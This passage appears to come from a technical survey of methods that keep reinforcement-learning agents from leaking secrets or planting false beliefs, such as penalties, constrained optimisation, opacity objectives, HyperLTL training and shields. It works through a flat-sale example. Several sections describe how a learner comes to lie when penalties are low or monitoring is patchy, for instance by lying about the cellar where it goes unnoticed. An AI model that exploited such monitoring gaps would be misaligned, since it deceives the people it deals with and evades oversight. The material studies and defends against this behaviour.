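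The timing of the penalty matters too. The formula "the buyer has at some point learned the reserve price" stays true once it becomes true, so a bolt that penalises it would repeat the penalty at every later step. A leak on turn two would then be penalised twice as much as a leak on turn three. De Giacomo and colleagues allow for a fact that marks the end of an episode, which lets the bolt apply the penalty once, at the end. But if the learner discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, a penalty applied twenty steps after the leak has only 12% of its original weight. Applying the penalty once, at the moment of the leak, avoids both problems.

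### A penalty is not a prohibition

De Giacomo and colleagues say that their learner conforms to the specification "as much as possible". How closely it conforms depends on the size of the rewards, and they do not address how to choose that size.

Suppose a sale is worth 10 to the seller, and lying about damp raises the chance of a sale from 0.3 to 0.8. Honesty then earns 3 on average and lying earns 8. With a penalty below 5 for each lie, the seller still does best by lying in every damp flat. If the designer notices only half of the lies, the penalty must exceed 10. In general, a penalty c deters lying only if

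c > (increase in the chance of a sale × value of the sale) / (chance that the designer notices the lie).

A penalty of 12 is therefore enough for a sale worth 10, but for a sale worth 30 it would have to exceed 30.

The average rate of detection can also be misleading. A designer who detects half of the lies might have an even chance of noticing each one, or might notice every lie about the living room and none about the cellar. In the second case, the seller can learn to lie about the cellar, and no penalty, however large, will stop it.

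The designer also can't solve this just by choosing a very large penalty, because monitoring produces false alarms. Suppose it flags 50% of lies and 30% of honest conversations. The penalty must then exceed 25 to deter lying, because lying raises the chance of being penalized by only 20 percentage points. At 25, an honest seller expects to earn 3 − 0.3 × 25 = −4.5 per conversation, and would do better by refusing to talk to buyers. Missed lies and false alarms are both likely when a rule is about beliefs, because the flags depend on a model of what the buyer thinks, either a hand-written ranking or a language model's estimate.

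If the MDP is finite, the monitoring is perfect and some policy always obeys the rule, a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy obey it. But training may stop short of an optimal policy. With a penalty of 20 and perfect detection, a seller who lies to one buyer in ten thousand gets only 0.0015 less reward per conversation than an honest one. That difference is hard to pick out when rewards are noisy.

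### Setting a limit instead of a price

In constrained optimisation, the designer sets a limit on how often the agent may break the rule, and the algorithm finds the penalty, so the designer does not have to decide how heavily to penalise a lie. A common method maximises the task reward minus a multiplier λ times the excess over the limit. It raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent is within the limit.

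A fixed penalty may not single out the best policy that the constraint permits. Suppose the seller may lie in at most 1% of damp flats. If x is the fraction of damp flats in which it lies, its average income is 3 + 5x, so the best permitted policy has x = 0.01. With a fixed penalty c, the seller maximises 3 + (5 − c)x, so it does best with x = 1 if c is below 5 and x = 0 if c is above 5. If c is exactly 5, every x is equally good, so no fixed penalty makes x = 0.01 the unique best choice.

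Skalse and Abate consider an objective that ranks policies by one reward until they reach a threshold, and by a second reward after that. They prove that no single reward function produces this ranking, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold. More generally, they show that a single reward can replace several only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of them.

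A limit on lies still depends on detecting them. If the designer notices half of all lies, a 1% limit on noticed lies permits 2% in total. The limit also applies only to the average rate, so the seller can save its permitted lies for the most valuable sales.

### Judging what the agent could have done

The rules so far concern what happens, but Skalse and Abate also study "modal" tasks, which depend on what is possible. In their example, an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting state. Rewarding the agent for returning would be wrong, because it doesn't have to return.

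Unlike an ordinary reward R(s, a), a modal reward R◇(s, a, τ) also depends on the transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. Skalse and Abate prove that for any one known τ, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as the modal reward. But no ordinary reward does so for every τ, unless the modal reward does not really depend on τ.

The proof is almost immediate. For a known environment, fixing τ in the modal reward gives an ordinary reward. The second half follows from the paper's definition of a modal reward that depends on τ only trivially. The theorem matters in practice because of a further argument, that reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments the designer has not mapped. To write the ordinary reward for "stay able to return", the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can get back.

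The result also depends on what it means for a reward to "express" a task. Skalse and Abate mainly use a strong definition, in which a task is an ordering of all policies and a reward must reproduce that ordering. In a weaker definition, a task is a single desired policy and the reward only has to make that policy optimal. Such a reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, since the designer can give 0 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for every other action. This avoids the limit only because the designer has already found the right policy. If a door starts locking behind the agent, the right policy may change, and the reward would then have to change too.

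Skalse and Abate prefer the strong definition because learners in complex environments rarely find an optimal policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect ones correctly. This is a good reason, but most designers don't need to rank *all* policies. A designer with a secrecy rule mainly wants to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, and a single reward cannot always do even that. Skalse and Abate describe work by Miura that defines a task as a set of good policies and a set of bad ones, and shows that constrained MDPs can express strictly more of these tasks than ordinary rewards can.

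The weaker definition also fails for policies that must be random. Suppose the seller will call one of two bidders first and wants an onlooker who knows its policy to be as uncertain as possible about which one it will call. The best policy is to toss a fair coin. But if an ordinary reward makes the coin toss optimal, always calling the same bidder is optimal too. Skalse and Abate make the same point with rock, paper, scissors.

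### What this means for ability rules

The ATEL rule ¬⟨⟨s⟩⟩F m means that the seller has no strategy that guarantees the buyer's mistake m, so it is also a statement about what is possible. If the rule applies only at the start of the sale, its truth depends on the game, not on the seller's policy. A reward for satisfying it would add the same amount to every policy's total, so the seller would learn nothing from it.

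An ability rule can influence training if it applies throughout the run and the agent's actions affect it. Suppose the building has one damp meter, which the buyer may borrow and the seller could throw away. The rule

G ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F (K_h d ∨ K_h ¬d)

requires that the buyer always remain able to find out whether the flat is damp. In a known game, a model checker can label every state in which the buyer has lost this ability. A penalty for entering those states is an ordinary reward. If the building acquires a second meter, throwing away the first one does no harm, and the designer has to run the model checker again.

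The seller's MDP does not contain enough information to compute these labels, because it represents the buyer's behaviour as fixed probabilities, while ⟨⟨h⟩⟩ depends on what the buyer could do if they chose to. The designer therefore needs a model of the game that includes the buyer's actions.

For the learner's own abilities, Skalse and Abate sketch a method that avoids listing states by hand. The learner estimates additional value functions, each measuring how well it could perform some other task from the present state, and the main reward depends on these estimates. For example, to discourage an agent from entering states close to danger, the designer subtracts from the main reward the value of a task that rewards reaching danger quickly. They have not implemented the method.

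In the flat sale, the additional value could be the highest probability with which the seller could mislead the buyer from the present state. This would improve on the ATEL rule. If an honest surveyor visits one flat in a thousand, the seller cannot guarantee the mistake under ATEL, but the value function gives 0.999. However, estimating this number requires the seller to learn how best to mislead buyers, and anyone with access to the value function could then use it to choose deceptive messages.

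### What training can guarantee

The operator G requires a rule to hold forever, which no fixed amount of experience can guarantee in an unknown environment. Suppose a seller deals with an endless series of buyers and uses a phrase that might mislead some of them. The false-belief rule holds with probability 1 if the phrase misleads nobody, but fails at some point with probability 1 if it misleads one buyer in a million. Even at that error rate, there is a 99% chance that the phrase will mislead nobody in 10,000 training conversations, leaving the learner with no evidence to distinguish the two cases. However long the training, some smaller error rate would probably go undetected.

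A discounted reward hides the difference for another reason. With a discount factor of 0.99, misleading one buyer in a million reduces the expected total reward by only about 0.0001 times the penalty. The two phrases therefore earn nearly the same reward, although one never breaks the rule and the other is certain to break it eventually. If the rule covers only the next 100 buyers, this discrepancy disappears, because the second phrase has only about a 0.01% chance of breaking it, which a learner can reasonably ignore.

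Hidden states make the problem harder. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) studies LTL objectives in POMDPs, where finding the best policy is undecidable even when the objective is only to reach a goal. When the objective requires something to happen infinitely often, it is undecidable whether any policy has a positive chance of success. But it is decidable whether some policy succeeds with probability 1, and the paper bases its reward on this.

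The "belief" in their method is the learner's belief state, not the observer's B_h. The method uses *winning supports*, which are sets of states where the same policy is certain to satisfy the formula from every state in the set. The reward for a belief is 1 if the states to which it gives nonzero probability form a winning support. Otherwise, the reward is the largest probability the belief gives to any winning support contained in those states, or 0 if there is none.

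The reward is based on the largest probability of any winning support rather than the total, because different winning supports may require different policies. For example, the seller of a damp flat must tell the trusting buyer "damp", but the suspicious buyer believes the opposite of whatever they hear. If the seller thinks the buyer is trusting with probability 0.8, a reward based on the total would be 1, because each buyer has a safe message. But no message is safe for both, so the correct value is 0.8, which the seller achieves by saying "damp".

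In a small test problem, an earlier method with an optimistic reward gave a success probability of 1 for a policy that never succeeded. Zhou and colleagues' method found a policy guaranteed to succeed with probability at least 0.8. It also handled combined models of more than 40,000 states, taking about three minutes to construct the reward and another three to plan.

The planner is still approximate. On a 50 × 50 grid, it achieved a probability of 0.334 for reaching a goal once while avoiding traps, and 0.530 for reaching the same goal infinitely often while avoiding them. With optimal policies, the first probability could not be lower than the second, because any run that reaches the goal infinitely often also reaches it once. On a 120 × 120 grid, the probability of reaching the goal once fell to zero. The method also needs a model of the environment, and Zhou and colleagues leave learning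 without one to future work.

*REBA* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way around undecidability. Earlier researchers found that the problem becomes decidable for certain POMDPs in which observations sometimes reveal the hidden state. A seller who regularly asks buyers what they have understood about the damp might create such observations, if the buyers answer truthfully.

### Maximising the observer's uncertainty

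The reward machine for secrecy assumes a buyer who does not know the seller's policy. For a buyer who does, what a message reveals changes with the policy, so no fixed reward for each message will do. Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, instead optimise a quantity that depends on the whole distribution of runs. Their objective is the conditional entropy of the secret Z given the observations Y,

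H(Z | Y) = −Σ P(z, y) log₂ P(z | y),

which measures in bits how uncertain the observer remains on average. The policy must also earn at least a set amount of task reward. They enforce this limit with an adjustable multiplier, as in constrained optimisation.

Entropy gives the early warning that the K rule lacks. Suppose half of all flats are damp. The seller always stays silent about a damp flat. It says "no damp" about a dry flat with probability x and otherwise stays silent. The buyer knows this policy.

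| x | Probability of damp after silence | Remaining uncertainty in bits | G ¬K_h d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | holds |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.69 | holds |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.24 | holds |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 | holds |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | fails |

To improve a policy, the algorithm uses the gradient of the entropy with respect to the policy's parameters. For each possible observation, Shi and colleagues form a matrix of the probabilities that the system produces that observation in one state and then moves to another. Multiplying the matrices for a sequence of observations gives the probability of the sequence and, from that, what the observer should conclude about the secret. The transition probabilities depend on the policy, so the algorithm can differentiate the result. With six possible observations and twelve steps there are over two billion sequences, so in practice the algorithm uses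 a sample of them. The earlier *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Bu and Fu, 2024) computed the gradient recursively over time steps.

In the 2025 experiments, a simulated robot crosses a grid with five unreliable sensors, and a second agent moves through a small graph:

| Secret | Remaining uncertainty | Maximum | Task reward (required) |
|---|---|---|---|
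| whether the robot ends in a secret location | 0.888 | 1 | 0.313 (0.3) |
| which of three places the robot started from | 1.01 | 1.58 | 0.311 (0.3) |
| the agent's progress on a temporal-logic task | 1.115 | 1.585 | 0.207 (0.2) |

In the last experiment, an observer who made the best possible guess was wrong 38.4% of the time. With a baseline that rewarded random actions, the observer was wrong about 20% of the time. An agent hides less by acting randomly than by exploiting the weaknesses of particular sensors.

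Shi and colleagues justify using entropy by Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on how often the observer guesses wrong. The bound is weak here. The form they use is undefined for a yes-or-no secret, and for three starting places with an entropy of 1.01 bits, it guarantees an error rate of only 1%. The measured error rate of 38.4% is better evidence.

They also show that memory can help. In one example, an agent has two steps to leave a room for one of two others, each with a sensor that detects it half the time. The best policy without memory leaves the observer with about 0.41 bits of uncertainty. An agent with memory can wait for one step and then leave, which gives the sensors only one chance to detect it and raises the uncertainty to 0.5 bits.

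Because entropy is an average, a policy can score well while revealing the secret completely to some observers. At x = 0.5, the score is 0.69 bits, but a quarter of all buyers hear "no damp" and know for certain that the flat is dry. The method is also unsuitable for the false-belief rule because it assumes an observer who knows the policy and draws the right conclusions from it, whereas a buyer who trusts a liar doesn't know the policy and draws the wrong ones.

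### Learning from a HyperLTL formula

Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HYPRL*, train directly on HyperLTL formulas. For a formula of the form ∀π ∃π′ ψ, their method, HypRL, has three steps:

1. *Skolemization* replaces "there is a run π′" with a function that produces π′ from π. The learner has to find this function.
2. A *robustness value* replaces true and false with a number that measures how far the runs are from violating or satisfying ψ. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" the higher. G takes the lowest value over time and F the highest.
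3. A standard algorithm learns a policy for each run together, with the robustness value as the reward.

In one example, a firefighter and a medic must put out fires and rescue victims while staying close together, and the medic must not enter a burning cell. On a 3 × 3 grid, agents trained with HypRL rescued the victims in about 144 steps on average, compared with 787 for agents trained by the same algorithm with a hand-written reward. On a 5 × 5 grid, the HypRL agents needed about 8,058 steps, and the agents with the hand-written reward did not finish within 10,000.

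In another test, two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL with a plain learner and with a learner behind a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions.

| Map | Steps: plain | Steps: shield | Steps: HypRL | Collisions: plain | Collisions: shield | Collisions: HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.5 | 75.2 | 11.9 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.53 |
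| SUNY | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 | 33.5 | 23.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

HypRL was faster than the shielded learner on three of the four maps, but on two it collided at least as often as the plain learner, within the margin of error. One possible reason is the way robustness values are combined. A collision has a value of −1, while an agent that has come no closer than eight cells to its goal has a value of −7. "And" takes the lower value, so the collision does not change the reward at that point. Collisions start to affect the reward only once both agents have come within two cells of their goals.

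### Whether a learned run can stand for a possible one

Secrecy about the damp has the ∀∃ form that HypRL accepts. HypRL would learn one policy for the actual sale and another for the witness, which is a matching run that differs on the damp. But the second policy actually generates the witness, while secrecy only requires that the buyer consider such a run possible.

The difference matters because HypRL maximises the *probability* that the two runs satisfy the formula. Suppose half of all flats are damp and the seller always stays silent. The witness for a sale of a damp flat must be a sale of a dry one, but the learner does not control whether the flat in the second run is dry. The two flats differ in dampness only half the time, so the seller scores 0.5 despite revealing nothing. If the buyer also sees whether it rains on each of ten days, with even odds each day, the weather in the two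 runs must match too, and the score falls to 1 in 2,048.

A designer could fix this by letting the second policy choose the hidden facts and the chance events, as long as each choice is possible. The witness would then work like Kupferman and colleagues' certificate, which is enough for a buyer who does not know the seller's policy. But a witness may exist even if training does not find one.

If the buyer knows the seller's policy, the witness must also be a run that this policy could produce. HypRL does not require this. Under its first policy, the seller might say "no damp" when a flat is dry and stay silent when it is damp, while under its second, the seller stays silent when a flat is dry. The second policy then supplies a matching witness for every silent sale of a damp flat. But the seller uses only the first policy, so a buyer who knows it can infer damp from silence.

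The designer would therefore have to use the same policy for both runs and let the witness differ only in the hidden facts and in chance events, including the seller's random choices. After each update, training would run the current seller on an imagined dry flat and check whether it could send the same messages. Even this test would pass a seller who is silent in only 1% of dry flats, because, like the K rule, it detects only leaks that make the buyer certain.

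## Blocking actions with a shield

A shield sits between the learner and its environment and blocks any action after which the learner could no longer be sure of keeping the rule. With a penalty, the learner can still break the rule and accept the penalty. Because the shield works from a model rather than from experience, it also protects the observer early in training, when a penalised learner is still learning which actions are penalised.

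*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the learner choose and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. In the second case, the learner may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because they bring little or no penalty. A seller might go on trying to say "no damp" in damp flats while the shield replaces every attempt with silence. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training, and without it this seller would lie about the damp.

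### Computing the shield

The designer supplies a safety formula and an abstract model of the environment. A formula expresses a safety property if every violation happens by some definite moment, after which nothing can undo it. Both G rules for the flat sale are of this kind. The model can leave out probabilities and anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must allow everything that the real environment might do. The algorithm then works as follows:

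1. Translate the formula into an automaton and combine it with the model. The result is a game in which the learner picks actions and the environment picks what else happens.
2. Start a set of dangerous states with those in which the learner has already broken the rule.
3. Add every state in which, whatever the learner does, the environment can move the game into the dangerous set.
4. Repeat step 3 until it adds nothing new.
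5. In each remaining state, allow exactly the actions that lead to another remaining state whatever the environment does.

Step 3 adds every state without an allowed action to the dangerous set, so each remaining state has at least one allowed action and the learner never gets stuck. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), the computation takes time linear in the size of the game. The game may be very large, though, particularly if its states contain information sets.

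In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a learner controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. Up to two litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It acts before the tank overflows because the learner could not close the valve in time if nobody drew any water.

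### The flat sale behind a shield

In the sale where the agency passes on only true statements, one of the nine reachable pairs of a true world and an information set breaks the secrecy rule. The seller can always remark on the weather, so step 3 adds no further pairs. In w1, where the flat is damp and the reserve low, the shield lets the seller say either "the flat is damp" or "the reserve reflects the flat's condition" and then blocks the other.

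Looking ahead matters more if the buyer can act too. Suppose that after each message the buyer may ask whether the flat is damp, and the agency insists on a truthful answer. There are now twelve reachable pairs, with these information sets:

| Information set | What an answer about damp would reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| {w1, w2, w3, w4} | only whether the flat is damp | safe |
| {w1, w2} | nothing new | safe |
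| {w3, w4} | nothing new | safe |
| {w1, w4} | whether the reserve is low | dangerous |
| {w1} or {w4} | nothing new | rule already broken |

After hearing "the reserve reflects the flat's condition", the buyer considers w1 and w4 possible and does not yet know the reserve price, but could learn it by asking one question. The shield therefore blocks this statement from the first turn, although the statement alone breaks no rule.

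For the false-belief rule and a trusting buyer with no prior leaning, the shield blocks "no damp" when the flat is damp and allows everything else. If the buyer assumes that flats are dry, no shield can enforce G ¬(d ∧ B_h ¬d), because a damp flat violates it before the seller speaks. Under X G ¬(d ∧ B_h ¬d), which applies only from the next step onward, the shield permits only the message "damp" when the flat is damp.

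All of this holds only within the model. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a vehicle out of states labelled "collision" but cannot make its vision system recognise an object. A belief shield also depends on the designer's model of how buyers think. If that model doesn't include buyers inferring dry walls from fresh paint, the shield lets the remark about the paint through.

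Allowing for more kinds of buyer makes the shield safer but also more restrictive. Suppose a buyer with no prior leaning might either trust the seller or believe the opposite of whatever the seller says. If the flat is damp, denying it could mislead the first kind of buyer and admitting it could mislead the second, so the shield allows only silence.

### When someone else can plant the belief

If we add a surveyor whom the buyer trusts over the seller, and who may wrongly report that a damp flat is dry, the surveyor can leave the buyer mistaken whatever the seller says. Step 3 therefore puts every state with a damp flat into the dangerous set, including the one in which the sale begins. It does so however rarely surveyors make mistakes, because the algorithm treats everyone except the learner as an opponent. Könighofer and colleagues note that no shield exists when there is no safe action,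 and that the practical remedy is to weaken the requirement.

The causal version of the rule is a suitable weakening. Its two-track automaton marks a state only if the buyer is mistaken on the actual track but not on the default track. A seller who always takes the default action keeps the two tracks identical, and so can never reach a marked state. A shield for this rule therefore always exists at the start, whatever other people can do.

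In the next table the flat is damp, the buyer has no prior leaning, the default is to say "damp", and the surveyor's behaviour does not depend on what the seller says.

| Seller's message | If the surveyor stays away | If the surveyor wrongly reports "dry" | Outcome rule | Causal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "damp" | no mistake | mistake on both tracks | unsafe | safe |
| silence | no mistake | mistake on both tracks | unsafe | safe |
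| "no damp" | mistake on the actual track only | mistake on both tracks | unsafe | unsafe |

If the surveyor may react to the seller, silence also becomes unsafe, because it could attract a careless surveyor who would have stayed away if the seller had said "damp". The shield then allows only the default action, so a cautious model of other people can still leave the seller with very little choice.

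### Duties to correct the buyer

With m again standing for the buyer's mistake about the damp, the requirement that the seller eventually correct every mistake is G(m → F ¬m). No finite conversation violates it, because the seller could still correct the mistake later. It is therefore a *liveness* property, and a shield never reaches a point where it must intervene to prevent a violation, since the seller could put off the correction forever without any single action breaking the rule.

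A shield can still block actions that would make the correction impossible, such as ending the conversation. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that for goals of the form "reach this, avoid that", such a shield is enough to guarantee the goal if the learner is *fair*, meaning that it keeps trying every allowed action in every situation that keeps recurring. A learner that always explores with some fixed probability is fair, but it may no longer be fair if it stops exploring after training. Even with a fair learner, the guarantee doesn't limit how long the buyer waits for the correction.

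A deadline turns the duty to correct mistakes into a safety property. If the seller must correct any mistake within ten turns and one honest message is enough to do so, the shield allows unrelated messages for nine turns and then blocks everything except the correction.

### When the agent cannot see what the observer assumes

The shields described so far take the observer's current information set or ranking as input. A real seller usually does not know whether a buyer assumes that flats are dry, so the sale is a POMDP. The shield then has to use the set of states that the *learner* considers possible.

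Carr and colleagues build shields on such sets. Whether a policy is certain to satisfy a reach-and-avoid goal depends only on which states are possible, not on their probabilities, so the designer needs to know which transitions can occur but not how often. For a pure prohibition, the model may include transitions that never happen, which only makes the shield stricter. In Carr and colleagues' experiments, learners that were given the possible states but no shield still made unsafe choices, because this information describes the past and not where an action may lead.

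This kind of shield can enforce a constraint on an observer's beliefs if the designer includes the observer's ranking in the hidden state. Only three rankings can occur in the flat sale with a trusting buyer. The seller knows the true world, so it has to track at most seven sets of rankings for each of four worlds, or 28 in all. Suppose the flat is damp and the seller doesn't know whether the buyer has no opinion or assumes it is dry. Under X G ¬m, silence is unsafe because it might leave the buyer mistaken, while saying "damp" is safe in both cases.

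The numbers grow quickly when the agent also has to guess what evidence the observer has seen, because the shield then works on sets of information sets, as the automaton for nested knowledge does. Carr and colleagues report that even without an observer, deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the POMDP.

### Accepting a small risk

If a surveyor is wrong only rarely, a designer may prefer to tolerate that risk. Könighofer and colleagues describe probabilistic shields, which allow an action if the learner could afterwards keep the probability of a violation within the next h steps to at most a threshold ε. The horizon h is usually finite because, in an endless process, even very rare errors are certain to happen eventually.

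The shield was tested on a simulated drone that delivers packages between buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind pushes it off course. Drones with shields set to risk thresholds of 3% and 5% learned faster and earned more reward than drones without a shield. They also did better than drones with a shield that allowed no risk, which had to fly all the way round the buildings.

However, the threshold does not limit the total risk. An abstract example from Könighofer and colleagues can be adapted to a seller who has four turns and a 10% limit on the probability of misleading the buyer. On each turn, the seller can speak plainly, which is harmless, or make an ambiguous remark, which misleads the buyer with probability 10%. The shield allows the ambiguous remark because the seller could speak plainly on every later turn and stay within the limit. If the remark does not mislead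 the buyer, the shield allows another on the next turn for the same reason. A seller who makes an ambiguous remark on all four turns misleads the buyer with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) fixes this by storing the remaining allowance in the state as a promised probability of staying safe. To act, the learner picks a probability distribution over actions and a new promise for each state that might follow. The shield accepts the choice only if the new promises, averaged over the possible outcomes, are at least as high as the old one.

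In the four-turn sale, the seller starts with a promise of 0.9. An ambiguous remark misleads the buyer with probability 0.1, and the promise is then 0. In the other 90% of cases, the promise must therefore be 1, since 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. After one ambiguous remark, the shield allows only plain speech for the rest of the sale.

The method also handles nested probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it on formulas such as

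P≥0.9(G P≥0.6(G ¬unsafe)),

with probability at least 0.9, the system always remains in states from which it has at least a 60% chance of never becoming unsafe. Their four test environments included a Pacman game with more than 100,000 states. The learner satisfies the formula throughout training, and the method can in principle find the best policy among those that do.

The logic has no knowledge or belief operator, but the designer can choose which states to label "unsafe". If the designer includes the buyer's ranking in the state and labels the states where the buyer is mistaken as unsafe, the formula becomes a rule about the buyer's beliefs. Its probabilities are still chances of events, not the buyer's degrees of confidence. The designer also has to supply the probability of each reaction the buyer might have, which requires much more information than listing the possible reactions.

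### A shield built on the learner's own beliefs

*A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning* (Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest existing system to an epistemic shield. The system represents an agent's beliefs with a *belief base*, a list of formulas. Agent i *explicitly* believes α, written △_i α, if α is on its list. It *implicitly* believes α, written □_i α, if α follows from the list together with shared background knowledge. For example, if a seller's list contains "the meter reads high" and the background knowledge is that high readings mean damp, the seller implicitly believes that the flat is damp.

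A belief base is much shorter than a model that lists every possible world. To check □_i α, a program uses a propositional logic solver to test whether the belief base and the background knowledge together imply α. Engesser and colleagues prove that checking is Θ₂ᵖ-complete when no □ occurs inside another. It then takes polynomial time with a polynomial number of NP queries, and the program can run these in parallel because none depends on the answer to another. With nested □ operators, checking is PSPACE-complete.

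Engesser and colleagues use the term belief base POMDP for a POMDP whose state includes the belief bases, so actions can change beliefs as well as facts. The learner L observes only its own belief base. For each action, the designer writes a shield formula that L can evaluate from this base alone. The shield allows the action only when the formula is true.

Their experiment uses a simple version of the Wumpus World, a standard test problem. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a 7 × 7 grid and has to reach the top right. Two motionless monsters, the wumpuses, stand on unknown cells. Entering one of these cells kills the agent, but a wumpus can be smelled from any adjacent cell. The shield formula for moving up is

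⋀ₓ,ᵧ (△_L pos(x, y) → □_L ¬wumpus(x, y+1)),

wherever the agent believes it is, it must be able to infer that there is no wumpus in the cell above. If the starting cell has no smell, for instance, the agent can infer that both neighbouring cells are clear.

The learner used Q-learning with a table entry for each pair of belief base and action. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for dying. Engesser and colleagues compared this plain learner with three variants: one with a bonus of 0.01 for each newly discovered smell, one with the shield, and one with both. They trained each variant ten times for about 30,000 episodes and tested every 200th policy on 100 starting positions.

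All four variants learned to reach the goal in most games. No agent died under the shield, but shielded agents took more steps. The shield alone gave the best score, measured as the success rate minus the death rate. Adding the bonus slightly lowered this score and slightly shortened the paths.

The shield also makes some games impossible to win. In 91 of the 1,081 ways to place the two wumpuses, at least one is next to the starting cell. The agent then smells a wumpus immediately and cannot infer that either neighbouring cell is clear. The shield therefore blocks every move out of the corner, while an unshielded agent could risk moving into one of those cells.

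The shield in this experiment concerns the learner's own beliefs about where it is safe to walk. Nobody else in the experiment has beliefs, and no formula restricts what the learner may cause an observer to believe. The framework allows for other agents whose true or false beliefs change as the learner acts, but Engesser and colleagues leave examples of this to future work. They propose, for instance, an artificial agent that learns to persuade a person to cycle to work by reasoning about the person's beliefs.

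Their shield formulas could already express part of the false-belief rule. For the flat sale, a designer might allow the seller to stay silent only if

□_L ¬(d ∧ △_h ¬d),

the seller can infer that the buyer does not explicitly hold the false belief. A matching formula for "no damp" would require □_L ¬d when the buyer is trusting. But neither formula covers the remark about the paint. That remark adds only a truth to the buyer's list, "the walls are freshly painted", and the false belief follows from it implicitly. To catch this, the shield would have to check □_L ¬(d ∧ □_h ¬d). This formula has one □ inside another, so it falls outside the fragment with the cheaper check.

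The shield formulas are also hand-written conditions on the next step, not the result of a fixpoint computation. That is enough in the wumpus grid because an agent in a safe cell can always stay put. In the sale where the buyer may ask about damp, checking only the next step would miss that saying "the reserve reflects the flat's condition" leads into a trap.

The French research project EpiRL helped to fund this work. It began in February 2023 and was planned to last 48 months. According to Baelde's project summary, *Epistemic Reinforcement Learning*, the project aims to combine epistemic planning with reinforcement learning and to test the result in a chatbot that debunks false claims about environmental issues. Such a chatbot would need a model of somebody else's false beliefs, which the wumpus experiment left out.

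### Checking a whole policy for deception

In an earlier experiment, published in 2023, Sahbane and colleagues tried to shield another agent's beliefs by using the causal-game definition of deception to reject whole policies during training. The method starts from a reference policy that the designer knows to be honest. Whenever the learner finds a better policy, a program runs it in every possible setting of the game and tests whether the learner would deceive the other player in any of them. If so, the learner discards the policy. Otherwise, the policy becomes the new reference.

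Sahbane and colleagues compared this with *path-specific objectives*, a method that removes a causal path from the game during training. They removed the path from the learner's action to the other player's decision. The learner then trains as though its actions could not influence the other player, so it has no incentive to deceive.

They used two games, each with a single step. The first was the war game, in which a weak signaller can avoid an attack by defending as a strong one would. Without any safeguard, the learner always defended. Both methods produced the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. Honesty lowers the signaller's average payoff in this game only slightly, from 2.9 to 2.8.

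In the second game, the learner sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, and sends a report to a player who has to bet on the number. The learner usually gains when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it gains more if the player bets on the next number instead. The player still does best by following the reports even if one in ten is false, so an unrestrained learner lies on those occasions.

| Method | War game | Betting game |
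|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | deceptive | deceptive |
| Path-specific objectives | best honest policy | honest, but learns nothing useful |
| Shield | best honest policy | best honest policy |

The learner can earn a reward in the betting game only by influencing the player, so cutting that path removed its reason to report truthfully as well as its reason to lie. Similarly, a seller trained as though buyers ignored every message would have no reason to lie about damp or to disclose it.

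Sahbane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. The optimal policies in both games are easy to find by hand, and the other player's policy never changes. In larger games, testing every setting would become impractical, and a designer might have to test a sample. The method needs a safe policy to start from, and nobody knows whether it would reach a good policy in general. It also doesn't check the starting policy. If the designer starts with a seller who keeps quiet to buyers who assume that flats are dry, the method treats that silence as honest.

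When used to enforce a belief constraint, the method lets through false beliefs that arise as by-products, because its definition doesn't cover them. Its advantage is that it judges whole policies. It could therefore account for the fact that a buyer can infer more from silence under some policies than under others, if the program computed the buyer's response to each new policy instead of holding it fixed. A fixed list of blocked actions cannot account for this difference.

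### Enforcing hyperproperties at run time

Another way to deal with an informed observer is to compare actual runs as they happen. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) describes an enforcer that watches a system's outputs across several runs. It takes over as soon as the next output would make it impossible to guarantee a HyperLTL formula. It then produces its own outputs instead of halting the system, because an observer could learn something from the halt.

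The runs can take place in parallel or one after another, as in a series of sales. In both settings the algorithms accept only formulas whose quantifiers are all ∀. A formula that requires some run to exist cannot in general be enforced, because the required run might still occur later. Secrecy about the damp (∀∃) and the false-belief rule (∀∀∃) both require such a run, so the algorithms accept neither.

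Observational determinism, which has the form ∀∀, does fit. The version Coenen and colleagues test requires any two runs to show the observer the same outputs for as long as their visible inputs are the same. For a series of flats, this keeps the damp secret by giving buyers who ask the same questions the same answers.

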